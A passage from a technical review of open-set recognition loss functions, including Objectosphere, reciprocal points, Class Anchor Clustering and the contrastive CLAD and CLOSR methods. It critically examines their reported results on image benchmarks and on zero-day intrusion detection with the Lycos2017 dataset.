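In the toy classifier, a background flow with the typical video embedding (3, 0) would have a loss of 3.05. The minimum loss is $\ln 3 = 1.10$, which the flow reaches at the origin, where all three probabilities are 1/3.

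The origin is not always the only such point, because an embedding perpendicular to every weight vector also produces equal logits. The full Objectosphere loss therefore controls length as well:

$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert h \rVert, 0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is known} \\ \lVert h \rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a background sample} \end{cases}$$

The loss pushes the embeddings of known examples to a length of at least $\xi$ and pulls those of background samples to zero. It has no class centres, so the softmax term determines how the classes are arranged.

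In the digit network, with Latin letters as background samples, the average length became 76.8 for digits and 2.2 for unknown images. Dhamija and colleagues then set each network's threshold so that it accepted one in a thousand Devanagari characters. At that setting, the network trained with softmax alone rejected every digit. A network with an extra background class classified 44% of the digits correctly, the entropic loss 87% and Objectosphere 91%, so most of the gain came from the entropic term.

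The gains were smaller in a larger network that used CIFAR-10 as the known classes and took its background and unknown inputs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. With 1% of unknown images accepted, the network correctly classified 34% of known images using the background class and 36% using Objectosphere. Multiplying the softmax probability by the length of the embedding raised the Objectosphere result to 43%.

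Training with letters as background samples helped the digit network reject photographs, but training with photographs did not help it reject letters. Background samples apparently have to resemble the known classes to be useful.

### Keeping the centres on a ring

Xia and colleagues move the known classes outwards without background samples. They start from generalised convolutional prototype learning (GCPL), an earlier method that classifies by distance to learned class centres and adds a penalty equivalent to center loss. GCPL does not limit where the centres go, so one can end up in the middle, where unknown inputs gather. The spatial location constraint adds a third term:

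$$L = -\log \frac{e^{-\lVert h - \mu_y \rVert}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert h - \mu_j \rVert}} + \lambda \lVert h - \mu_y \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of known classes, $r_i$ is the distance from centre $i$ to the mean of all the centres, and $\bar r$ is the average of these distances. The last term is their variance. Suppose four centres lie at the corners of a square, each 10 units from the middle, and a fifth lies in the middle. The distances are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0, and the variance is 20. If all five lie on a circle centred on their mean, the variance is zero.

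The variance is also zero for a very small circle, so this term alone does not push the classes outwards. The first term does, because it separates them.

Xia and colleagues reject inputs by distance to the nearest centre. They report an AUROC of 0.861 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.828 for GCPL, but they took the GCPL figure from its own paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. Other researchers have since applied the loss to DDoS attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines.

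### Reciprocal points

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points*, reverse the role of the class centre. Each class gets a learned reciprocal point $P_k$, which represents everything that does not belong to the class. An input is more likely to belong to class $k$ the further it lies from $P_k$:

$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\gamma\, d(h, P_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma\, d(h, P_j)}}$$

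In this formula $d$ is the squared distance and $\gamma$ is a constant, set to 1 in the experiments.

Suppose a one-dimensional embedding places video flows at 5 and messaging flows at −5, with the reciprocal point of video at −1 and that of messaging at 1. A video flow has a squared distance of 36 to the video point and 16 to the messaging point. The classifier chooses the class whose reciprocal point is farthest away, so it labels the flow as video. An unknown flow at 0 has a squared distance of 1 to both points. The classifier rejects this flow as unknown because even its largest distance is small.

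Without a further constraint, the known classes could spread out indefinitely, so the method, called RPL, adds a penalty that keeps each class at about a learned distance $R$ from its own reciprocal point. The known classes end up around the edge of a bounded region, and unknown inputs are expected to fall inside it.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, refined this into ARPL. They subtract the dot product $h \cdot P_k$ from the distance, so that a class must also point away from its reciprocal point. They also apply the penalty only beyond the margin, as $\max(d_e - R, 0)$, where $d_e$ is the squared distance divided by the embedding dimension. A variant, ARPL+CS, trains a second network to generate "confusing samples", which are images that look real but lie about equally far from all reciprocal points. It uses these images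 as artificial unknown inputs.

RPL performs much worse without its margin penalty. Chen, Qiao and colleagues tested RPL on photographs of 300 aircraft types, 180 known and 120 unknown. AUROC was 0.646 without the penalty and 0.831 with it, compared with 0.771 for ordinary softmax training. Adding GCPL's pull towards class centres raised AUROC to 0.841, so keeping classes compact can complement pushing them outward.

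### Class Anchor Clustering

Class Anchor Clustering (CAC), by Miller and colleagues, fixes the class centres instead of learning them. It works in the logit space, which has one dimension per known class, and places the centre of class $i$ at $\alpha$ on axis $i$. With three classes and $\alpha = 10$, the value they use, the centres are (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). Every pair is the same distance apart, so the centres of similar classes cannot be closer together than those of dissimilar ones.

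Let $d_j$ be the distance from an embedding to anchor $j$ and $y$ the correct class. The loss has two terms:

$$L_{CAC} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{d_y - d_j}\Big) + \lambda\, d_y$$

The first, the tuplet term, is small when the correct anchor is much closer than the others. It depends only on differences between distances, so an embedding can move away from all the anchors without increasing it. The second, the anchor term, prevents this by penalising the distance to the correct anchor. Unlike center loss, it doesn't square that distance, so the pull doesn't grow as the embedding gets further away.

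After training, Miller and colleagues replace each anchor with the mean embedding of the correctly classified training examples of its class. The rejection score for class $i$ combines absolute and relative distance:

$$\gamma_i = d_i\left(1 - \frac{e^{-d_i}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}}\right)$$

The classifier reports the input as unknown if the smallest $\gamma_i$ exceeds the threshold. Miller and colleagues argue that the further an input lies from the centres, the more likely the classifier is to reject it. The arithmetic gives only partial support for this:

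| Embedding | Distance to nearest anchor | Smallest $\gamma_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Typical known input, (8, 1, 1) | 2.4 | 0.0003 |
| Unknown input at the origin, (0, 0, 0) | 10 | 6.7 |
| Unknown input far out, (30, 0, 0) | 20 | 0.0004 |

The input at the origin gets a score that clearly marks it as unknown, but the far-out one scores almost like a known input, although it is 20 units from the nearest anchor. This happens because the score's second factor shrinks exponentially as one anchor becomes much closer than the others, which outweighs the distance. Reciprocal points have a similar weakness. In the one-dimensional example, an unknown flow at 50 would be classified as video with more certainty than a typical video flow.

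The table compares the losses. Its last column shows whether the proposed score would reject an input that lies far beyond a known class, in the same direction from the origin.

| Loss | Attracts | Repels | Where unknown inputs should fall | Rejects far-out inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center loss | Embeddings to own centre | Nothing (softmax separates classes) | Away from every centre | Yes, with distance to nearest centre |
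| Contrastive-center loss | Embeddings to own centre | Embeddings from other centres | Not specified | No score proposed |
| ii-loss | Embeddings to own class mean | The two closest class means | Gaps between classes | Yes |
| MMF extension | Depends on the loss it extends | Class means from the origin, through their largest coordinate | Near the origin | Yes, with distance to nearest centre |
| Objectosphere | Background samples to the origin | Known examples from the origin | Near the origin | No |
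| Spatial location constraint | Embeddings to own centre, centres to a common ring | Embeddings from other centres | Middle of the ring | Yes |
| RPL and ARPL | Known classes into a bounded region | Embeddings from own reciprocal point | Inside the region, near the reciprocal points | No |
| Class Anchor Clustering | Embeddings to a fixed anchor | Embeddings from other anchors | Between the anchors | Hardly |

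### What the image experiments showed

Researchers tested most of these methods on the same image benchmarks. For MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10, they picked six classes at random as known and treated the other four as unknown. For TinyImageNet, they used 20 known and 180 unknown classes. They averaged the AUROC over five random splits.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
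|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, from earlier work | 0.978 | 0.886 | 0.677 | 0.577 |
| Class Anchor Clustering | 0.991 | 0.941 | 0.801 | 0.760 |
| Spatial location constraint | 0.994 | 0.952 | 0.861 | 0.749 |
| ARPL | 0.996 | 0.963 | 0.901 | 0.762 |
| ARPL+CS | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.910 | 0.782 |

The new losses have reported gains of 12 to 23 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 to 20 on TinyImageNet, but the figures come from different papers and the comparisons are shaky. For example, C2AE, an older method that reconstructs its input, scores 0.711 on CIFAR-10 in Miller and colleagues' table and 0.895 in Chen, Peng and colleagues' table.

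Comparisons within one paper are more informative. Miller and colleagues trained the same network with several distance losses:

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Center loss, learned centres | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Center loss, fixed anchors | 0.786 | 0.765 |
| Anchor term only, fixed anchors | 0.751 | 0.749 |
| Tuplet loss only, fixed anchors | 0.739 | 0.717 |
| Full CAC, fixed anchors | 0.803 | 0.772 |

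Using fixed anchors improved center loss by two to three points, and CAC added at most two more. On TinyImageNet, CAC beat center loss with fixed anchors by 0.7 points, less than the 1.5-point standard deviation of its results across splits. Ordinary center loss already scored 16 points above the published softmax figure, so the anchors and the tuplet term explain only a small part of CAC's advantage over softmax.

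Training with the anchors also took about half as many passes through the data. Performance fell more slowly than with learned centres as the number of known classes grew, probably because each mini-batch then contains few examples from which to learn each centre. On SVHN, however, CAC did slightly better with learned centres.

CAC also left a lot of overlap between known and unknown inputs. Miller and colleagues measured this overlap with a coefficient that is 1 when two distributions are identical. On TinyImageNet, the coefficient for distances to the nearest centre was 0.984 with softmax training and 0.913 with CAC.

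The ranking of methods can depend on how strict the threshold is. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and part of CIFAR-100 as the unknown ones, CAC correctly classified 74% of known images when it accepted 10% of unknown ones, against 66.5% for Objectosphere. When only 1% of unknown images were accepted, Objectosphere correctly classified 43% of known images and CAC 32.5%. Objectosphere was trained on background samples from other CIFAR-100 classes, which may have helped.

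The ARPL results suggest that the published softmax figures were too low. Chen, Peng and colleagues trained their own softmax network and reported an area under the OSCR curve of 0.838 on CIFAR-10. That area counts only known inputs that the classifier also labels correctly, so it can never exceed AUROC for the same score. The retrained softmax network must therefore have had an AUROC of at least 0.838, not the published 0.677, which leaves at most 6 points of ARPL's 22-point advantage. On the OSCR measure, ARPL scored 0.866 on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet it scored 0.623 against 0.608 for softmax, with standard deviations of 0.033 and 0.051.

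Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested this suspicion. Across softmax, ARPL and ARPL+CS on the standard benchmarks, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. They then improved the softmax network by training it for longer, distorting the training images in more varied ways and adding label smoothing, which replaces all-or-nothing target probabilities with slightly softer ones. They also used the largest logit as the score instead of the largest softmax probability. The logit keeps growing with the length of the embedding, whereas the probability levels off near 1, so the new score can make use of the short embeddings of unknown inputs without a special loss.

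The improved softmax network beat the best published results on four of the six benchmarks. When Vaze and colleagues gave ARPL the same training improvements, its advantage over softmax became negligible.

The correlation was weaker at a larger scale. With 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown classes from ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs, it was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't. But within a single family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

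The old benchmarks are now little use for ranking these losses. Scores on MNIST are too close to 1 to show differences, and a lead over the early softmax figures may only reflect better training. Vaze and colleagues proposed the Semantic Shift Benchmark as a replacement. It uses bird species, car and aircraft models, and ImageNet classes, and grades unknown classes by their similarity to the known ones. They found a negligible difference between ARPL and a well-trained softmax classifier on this benchmark too.

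## Contrastive losses and their use on zero-day attacks

Contrastive losses compare embeddings with one another, whereas center loss and most of its successors compare each embedding with a point that represents a class. They pull two flows together if both belong to the same class and push them apart if they don't. Wilkie and colleagues adapted this idea to detect zero-day attacks, and they report much better results than earlier methods on one public dataset.

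### Pairs, triplets and batches

The simplest version works on pairs. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, pass two examples through the same encoder, an arrangement known as a Siamese network, and measure the distance $D$ between the two embeddings. With $Y = 0$ for a similar pair and $Y = 1$ for a dissimilar one, the contrastive loss is

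$$L = (1-Y)\,\tfrac{1}{2}D^2 + Y\,\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\, m - D)^2$$

Contrastive loss pulls similar pairs together at any distance, but pushes dissimilar pairs apart only while they are closer than the margin $m$. With a margin of 5 in the toy embedding of video, messaging and gaming, two video flows at (3, 0) and (4, 1) have a loss of 1. A video flow at (3, 0) and a messaging flow at (0, 3) are 4.24 apart, so their loss is 0.29. A gaming flow at (−3, −3) is 6.7 from the same video flow, so that pair's loss is zero. Without the repelling term, the encoder could bring the loss to zero by giving every input the same embedding, which is also how center loss fails without softmax.

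Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, object that the pair loss tries to squeeze all photographs of one person onto a single point. Their triplet loss compares three examples at a time: an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ from the same class and a negative $n$ from another class. It requires only that the positive be closer to the anchor than the negative is, by a margin $\alpha$:

$$L = \sum \max\big(0,\; \lVert h_a - h_p \rVert^2 - \lVert h_a - h_n \rVert^2 + \alpha\big)$$

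All embeddings have length 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. If the positive is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the anchor, the loss is 0 for a negative at 0.9 and 0.1 for a negative at 0.6. A class can therefore stay spread out as long as other classes are far enough away.

Most triplets soon satisfy the condition and contribute nothing further to training, so Schroff and colleagues had to search for informative ones. Always choosing the closest negative could collapse every embedding to the same point early in training. They instead used "semi-hard" negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin. To find enough of them, they used mini-batches of about 1,800 photographs, with around 40 per person.

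The supervised contrastive loss removes the search. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare each anchor with every other example in the mini-batch at once. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of example $i$, scaled to length 1, $P(i)$ the other examples of its class and $A(i)$ all the other examples. Then

$$L = \sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

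This is softmax loss with the other examples in place of the classifier's weight vectors. The temperature $\tau$, which Khosla and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how much the closest negatives dominate. For an anchor with a similarity of 0.9 to its positive and a single negative, the loss at $\tau = 0.1$ is 0.02 if the negative's similarity is 0.5, and 0.47 if it is 0.85. Hard examples therefore get large gradients automatically. With one positive and one negative, the formula reduces to a form of triplet loss.

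Triplet training can be used directly for open-set recognition if background samples are available. In *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024) treat all known classes as positives for one another and background samples as negatives, and use a separate network to label known inputs. They report an AUROC of 0.975 on CIFAR-10, against 0.781 for ARPL+CS. However, the background samples came from half of the unknown classes, so the result is weak evidence of performance on classes that nobody could sample in advance.

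### Comparing samples instead of centres

The attraction in a pairwise loss differs less from center loss than it might seem. For $n$ embeddings of one class with mean $\bar h$,

$$\sum_{i<j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 = n \sum_{i} \lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert^2$$

Pulling every same-class pair together is the same as pulling every embedding towards the exact class mean, with a weight of $n$. The pairwise loss also pushes different classes apart, while center loss relies on softmax to do this.

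Contrastive losses can require many comparisons. A training set of 10,000 flows in ten equal classes contains 50 million pairs and about 90 billion triplets, whereas comparing every flow with every class centre takes only 100,000 distances. Hadsell and colleagues had about 18 million dissimilar pairs from just 6,000 images of digits. Training on mini-batches avoids most of this computation, because the encoder processes each example once and distances between embeddings are quick to calculate. The mini-batch must then be large enough to contain useful comparisons. Khosla and colleagues used up to 6,144 images, though they did slightly better with 256 images and a memory of 8,192 stored embeddings, which took much less computing power.

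Rare classes make this harder. The smallest attack class in the Lycos2017 training data, cross-site scripting, has only 661 of the 1.84 million flows. These attacks plant malicious scripts in web pages. A random mini-batch of 256 flows has about a 1 in 11 chance of containing at least one of these flows, and about a 1 in 250 chance of containing the two needed for a same-class pair. Center loss works with only one, because it stores the centre between mini-batches.

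Adding up all pairs would also favour common classes more than center loss does, since a class with ten times as many flows has about a hundred times as many same-class pairs. The supervised contrastive loss corrects for this by dividing by $|P(i)|$, and Wilkie and colleagues also sample their mini-batches to balance the classes. With such corrections, pairs can help a rare class, because even the roughly 330 cross-site scripting flows in the training half form over 54,000 pairs with one another, and many more with flows from other classes.

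Wilkie and colleagues give another reason to expect contrastive losses to cope with class imbalance. Softmax training estimates the probability of a class given a flow, which depends on how common the class is. The supervised contrastive loss instead estimates $P(x \mid y)/P(x)$, the likelihood of the flow within the class relative to its likelihood in all traffic, so the frequency of the class is no longer a factor in the estimate.

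Rejecting unknown flows still requires a reference point after training. This can be the nearest training example, but then the training set has to be kept and searched. In Wilkie and colleagues' open-set comparison, a Siamese network that worked this way took 19 milliseconds per flow, compared with 0.4 milliseconds for a method that stores one centre per class. Class centres can also be computed when training ends, as in the malware detector CADE, but a triplet loss doesn't guarantee that the mean of a spread-out class represents it well. Some methods use class prototypes during contrastive training. *Supervised contrastive learning over prototype-label embeddings for network intrusion detection* (Lopez-Martin, Sanchez-Esguevillas and colleagues, 2022) proposes one such method.

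### CLAD: one cluster for benign traffic

The contrastive losses above treat all classes alike, so in intrusion detection they pull each known attack class together just as they do benign traffic. Wilkie and colleagues argue that this builds in the closed-world assumption, because the encoder learns what the known attacks look like and a zero-day attack may not resemble any of them. Their loss, CLAD (Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection), uses only benign flows as anchors and known attacks only as negatives.

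CLAD models benign traffic with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a normal distribution on the surface of a sphere. For embeddings $z$ of length 1, its density is

$$p(z) = C(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, \mu \cdot z}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean direction, $\kappa$ is the concentration and $C(\kappa)$ makes the density integrate to 1. At $\kappa = 0$ the distribution is uniform over the sphere. As $\kappa$ grows, it concentrates symmetrically around $\mu$. At $\kappa = 5$, the density at right angles to $\mu$ is 0.7% of the density at $\mu$.

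The derivation starts from the likelihood ratio between benign traffic and known attacks, with one such distribution for each. Let $d(z, z') = (1 - z \cdot z')/2$, which is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 0.5 at right angles and 1 for opposite vectors. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood ratio of a benign flow is then

$$\kappa_0\, d(z, \mu_0) - \kappa_1\, d(z, \mu_A)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the centre of benign traffic and $\mu_A$ that of the known attacks. Minimising it pulls benign flows towards their own centre and away from that of the attacks.

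Computing both centres at every step would be expensive, so Wilkie and colleagues replace the distance to a centre with the average distance to the flows of that group in the mini-batch. The substitution works because the average distance rises linearly with the distance to the centre. They then set the two concentrations equal, square the distances and arrive at

$$L_{\text{CLAD}} = \frac{1}{|B_0|}\sum_{i \in B_0}\left[\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} d(z_i,z_p)^2 + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n \in N(i)}\big(1-d(z_i,z_n)\big)^2\right]$$

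$B_0$ contains the benign flows of the mini-batch, $P(i)$ the other benign flows and $N(i)$ the known attacks. The squares do not follow from the likelihood ratio, so the distribution motivates the loss more than it determines it. Some example costs:

| Pair | Angle between embeddings | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two benign flows | 10° | 0.0001 |
| Two benign flows | 90° | 0.25 |
| Benign flow and known attack | 10° | 0.98 |
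| Benign flow and known attack | 90° | 0.25 |
| Benign flow and known attack | 180° | 0 |

In CLAD, a known attack whose embedding is at right angles to benign traffic still adds to the loss. An attack adds nothing to the loss only at the opposite pole of the sphere, so training pushes all known attacks there. CLAD never pulls two attacks together directly, but when benign traffic forms a tight cluster, only one point is opposite it, so the known attacks form a cluster too. This weakens the claim that CLAD models only benign traffic.

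After training, the rejection score of a flow is $-z \cdot \mu_0$, where $\mu_0$ is the mean of the benign training embeddings rescaled to length 1. Replacing the mean with the median or other summaries changed validation AUROC by about 0.00001. Scoring by distance to the nearest training neighbour, the usual choice for contrastive models, lowered AUROC from 0.9996 to 0.645.

### CLOSR: a separate sphere for each known class

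CLAD can detect that a flow is malicious but cannot identify the attack. Its extension, CLOSR (Contrastive Learning for Open-Set Recognition), gives each known class $c$ its own linear projection $h_c$ from a shared encoder onto a separate sphere. CLOSR applies the CLAD loss there, with class $c$ in place of benign traffic and all other known classes as negatives.

The separate spheres avoid crowding. Two class centres on one sphere can be 180° apart, but 12 can be equally spaced at most about 95° apart. Each class needs an extra projection, which Wilkie and colleagues acknowledge would become a burden with thousands of classes.

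A flow gets the label of the class whose centre $\mu_c$ it is most similar to on that class's sphere. Softmax turns the similarities into probabilities $P(c \mid x)$, and the rejection score is

$$s(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\big(h_c(x) \cdot \mu_c\big)^2$$

The idea is that training has never placed zero-day flows anywhere in particular, so their embeddings should point in nearly random directions. In a sphere with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, so the similarities should be close to zero. For a known flow, the similarity is close to 1 on its own class's sphere and close to −1 on the others, and squaring makes all of these large. An example with three classes:

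| Flow | Similarity to the class centre on each sphere | Rejection score |
|---|---|---|
| Known flow | 0.99, −0.98, −0.97 | −0.97 |
| Unknown flow in random directions | 0.10, −0.20, 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Unknown flow near every opposite pole | −0.90, −0.90, −0.90 | −0.81 |

The last row shows a weakness in the score. Training sends flows from other classes to the opposite pole of a sphere, so a flow that looks unlike every known class could land near that pole on every sphere. It would then score almost the same as a known flow.

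Such flows may have been uncommon in the experiments. Wilkie and colleagues compared this score with an energy score, which sums $e^{h_c(x) \cdot \mu_c}$ over the classes and would correctly treat the flow in the last row as the most unusual of the three. With two attack classes held out of training, their score reached an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.980 for the energy score and 0.952 when using only the predicted class's sphere.

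### Results on Lycos2017

Lycos2017 is a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, five days of traffic that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded on a test network. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, found miscalculated features and doubtful labels in the original, so they rebuilt the flows from the recorded packets. Wilkie and colleagues split the flows from each class evenly between the training and test sets, but kept two classes, Heartbleed and SQL injection, out of training as stand-ins for zero-day attacks. SQL injection inserts database commands into a web application through its input fields.

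They tuned each neural network with 200 random combinations of settings, using cross-validation on the training set, and averaged the test results over 20 training runs. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacks from benign traffic. Its last two rows come from *Contrastive Self-Supervised Network Intrusion Detection using Augmented Negative Pairs* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same dataset and holds out the same two classes.

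| Detector | Training data | Known attacks | Heartbleed | SQL injection | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAD | Benign and known attacks | 0.9999 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Ordinary neural network | Benign and known attacks | 0.9996 | 0.072 | 0.996 | 0.534 |
| Siamese network | Benign and known attacks | 0.9991 | 0.692 | 0.997 | 0.845 |
| DUAD | Benign only | 0.935 | 0.987 | 0.884 | 0.936 |
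| DAE-LR | Benign only | 0.911 | 0.9998 | 0.778 | 0.889 |
| SimSiam (2025) | Benign only | 0.893 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.981 |
| CLAN (2025) | Benign and distorted benign | 0.961 | 0.998 | 0.897 | 0.947 |

DUAD and DAE-LR are autoencoders, networks that compress a flow and then reconstruct it, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. SimSiam learns to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same flow.

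The ordinary network's near-chance average on the zero-day classes is due entirely to its poor performance on Heartbleed. On SQL injection, every detector trained on known attacks was almost perfect. CLAD was the only detector in the 2026 comparison to do well on both classes. DAE-LR did better on Heartbleed, though, raising false alarms on 0.08% of benign traffic to catch 95% of those flows, compared with 0.73% for CLAD.

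Like CLAD, CLAN gathers benign traffic into one cluster and scores flows by their distance to its centre, but its negatives are benign flows with some features replaced by random values, whereas CLAD's are real attacks. CLAD scored 0.998 on SQL injection against CLAN's 0.897, while the Heartbleed score hardly changed. Training on known attacks seems to have helped CLAD detect SQL injection, the zero-day class that resembles them.

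The 2025 results also reduce CLAD's lead over detectors trained without attacks. CLAD leads DUAD, the best anomaly detector in the 2026 comparison, by 0.061, but it leads SimSiam, which that comparison omits, by only 0.015. A rerun can produce a difference of that size, as DUAD averaged 0.905 on the same two classes in the 2025 paper and 0.936 in the 2026 one.

For open-set recognition, CLOSR has to separate the two zero-day classes from all known traffic, including known attacks, and label the known flows correctly:

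| Method | Accuracy on known classes | Open-set AUROC | OpenAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSR | 0.9953 | 0.974 | 0.969 |
| Autoencoder plus random forest | 0.9966 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| CROSR | 0.9949 | 0.748 | 0.745 |
| Siamese network | 0.9977 | 0.721 | 0.719 |
| OpenMax | 0.9956 | 0.720 | 0.717 |

OpenMax and CROSR add a rejection rule to a trained classifier by modelling how far known flows lie from their class centres. CROSR also trains its network to reconstruct the input.

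CLOSR has a large advantage in rejecting unknown flows, but it does worse on known traffic than its small loss in accuracy suggests. It makes twice as many errors as the Siamese network, with a false-positive rate of 0.53% against 0.07% and a macro-F1 of 0.853 against 0.903. Wilkie and colleagues suggest using CLOSR only to reject unknown flows and leaving the labels to the Siamese network, which raises OpenAUC to 0.972. This would bring back the Siamese network's slow search through the training set.

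### How much two tiny classes can show

Rosay and colleagues report 11 Heartbleed flows and 12 SQL injection flows, against 1.4 million benign flows. The zero-day results are therefore based on 23 attack flows.

With so few flows, one flow can change the result a lot. One SQL injection flow that scores as more benign than all benign traffic lowers that class's AUROC by 0.083, so CLAD's 0.114 lead over DUAD on SQL injection is equivalent to one or two such flows. False-alarm rates are even more sensitive. Catching 95% of the 11 Heartbleed flows means catching all 11, so the threshold depends on the one that is hardest to detect. At that threshold, CLAD wrongly flags 0.73% of the benign flows in the test set, or roughly 5,000.

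Wilkie and colleagues report that CLAD's improvement in mean AUROC is statistically significant (p < 0.01). Their test compares 20 training runs, all scored on the same 23 flows. It shows that the gain does not come from lucky starting weights, but not that it would hold for other attacks, or even for other Heartbleed flows. Even if a detector caught all 11 flows, its true detection rate could be as low as 76% at the 95% confidence level. That figure assumes the flows are independent, which is unlikely because they come from one attack on one server.

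SQL injection is also a weak stand-in for a zero-day attack. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2017* page lists three attacks by one machine on one web server on the morning of 6 July 2017: password guessing from 9:20 to 10:00, cross-site scripting from 10:15 to 10:35 and SQL injection from 10:40 to 10:42. Half of the flows from the other two attacks are in the training data, which would explain why even the ordinary network scores 0.996 on SQL injection.

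Heartbleed is less familiar to a classifier, but its port number may make it easy to spot. It ran on port 444, whereas encrypted web traffic normally uses 443. Rosay and colleagues removed addresses and source ports from the input in their own tests but apparently kept the destination port. If Wilkie and colleagues kept it too, the unusual port may have made the flows stand out.

Known attacks in this dataset are so easy to detect that they are a weak test of a loss. Rosay and colleagues trained a decision tree that separated them from benign traffic with 99.92% accuracy, and CLAD's significant gain on known attacks is 0.00007 in AUROC. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* also reports errors in how the creators of CIC-IDS2017 carried out the attacks, which rebuilding the flows cannot fix.

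### Where zero-day flows land

Wilkie and colleagues also measured where different kinds of traffic lie in the embedding. They held out two further attack classes, which they don't name, so the measurements don't cover Heartbleed or SQL injection. They trained one model with CLAD and one with the ordinary contrastive loss. The table shows the mean distance of each kind of traffic from the benign centre, measured as 1 minus the cosine of the angle. A distance of 0 means the same direction as the centre, 1 means at a right angle to it and 2 means the opposite direction.

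| Traffic | CLAD | Angle for CLAD's mean | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.0038 | 5° | 0.0019 |
| Zero-day attacks | 0.043 | 17° | 0.00002 |
| Known attacks | 1.92 | 157° | 1.16 |

Under the contrastive loss, zero-day flows lie almost exactly on the benign centre, closer on average than benign flows do. The embeddings still contain the information needed to separate the two classes, because a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both can tell them apart, but distance to the centre doesn't reflect it. CLAD places zero-day flows about 11 times as far from the centre as the average benign flow, which is an improvement for a detector that relies only on distance.

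The measured distances don't support Wilkie and colleagues' description of the zero-day flows as lying in an intermediate region, consistent with the right angles that CLOSR's score assumes. The zero-day flows are on the benign side of the sphere, about 2% of the way to the known attacks. Their distance is 0.043, with a standard deviation of only 0.011, whereas flows pointing in random directions would have a mean distance of 1. This measurement comes from a CLAD model, so zero-day flows might behave differently in CLOSR's projections, and Wilkie and colleagues did find that zero-day embeddings vary along more dimensions than those of known traffic. Distances on CLOSR's own spheres would test this directly, but they do not report any.

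A likely reason for the short distance is that CLAD learns whichever features separate benign traffic from the known attacks. The encoder therefore places an unknown attack that lacks those features near the benign centre, and only its slight remaining differences from benign traffic move it outwards.

Detection then depends on benign traffic lying even closer to the centre. Since the mean benign distance is 0.0038, at most 9% of benign flows can lie beyond 0.043, and the real share is probably much smaller. But the standard deviation of the benign distances is 0.063, about 17 times their mean, so most benign flows must lie almost on the centre while a few lie very far from it, past the zero-day attacks. A threshold that catches the zero-day flows has to be about 0.02, very close to the benign cluster, even though the known attacks are almost at the other end of the sphere. A modest change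 in benign traffic could push many flows past that threshold.

The margin experiments do not show whether pushing known attacks to the opposite pole helps zero-day detection. Wilkie and colleagues varied the margin, the distance beyond which a known attack adds nothing to the loss, from 0.1 to 1, where 1 is the opposite pole. With squared distances, AUROC rose steadily as the margin approached 1, and the separate search for the best settings also always selected 1. Both tests used known attack classes, to keep the zero-day classes out of the tuning. A smaller margin might leave zero-day flows closer to benign traffic or further from it, and the published experiments do not test which.

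## Turning distances into a decision to reject

An encoder only places a flow in the embedding. To decide whether the flow is unknown, the classifier also needs a rejection score and a threshold. Sharma and colleagues compared softmax confidence with distance on the same traffic embedding and found that the choice of score alone can change the outcome a lot.

### Straight-line distance and angle

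The simplest score is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance to the nearest class centre, $\min_c \lVert h - \mu_c \rVert$. A threshold on this score accepts everything inside a ball of the same radius around each centre, so it suits round clusters of equal size. Center loss favours round clusters because it penalises a given distance equally in all directions, but it doesn't guarantee them.

Cosine distance uses only the angle between an embedding and a centre:

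$$s_{\cos}(x) = \min_c \left(1 - \frac{h \cdot \mu_c}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert \mu_c \rVert}\right)$$

For each class, a cosine threshold accepts a cone that starts at the origin and widens without limit. In the toy embedding of video, messaging and gaming, the unknown flow at (12, 6) points in the same direction as an embedding at (2, 1), which is only 1.4 units from the video centre. Any cosine threshold that accepts one accepts the other, although the unknown flow is 10.8 units from that centre. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, warn that cosine distance may fail to limit open space for this reason. The problem disappears if the network scales all embeddings to length 1, because no embedding can then lie far from the origin.

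### Mahalanobis distance

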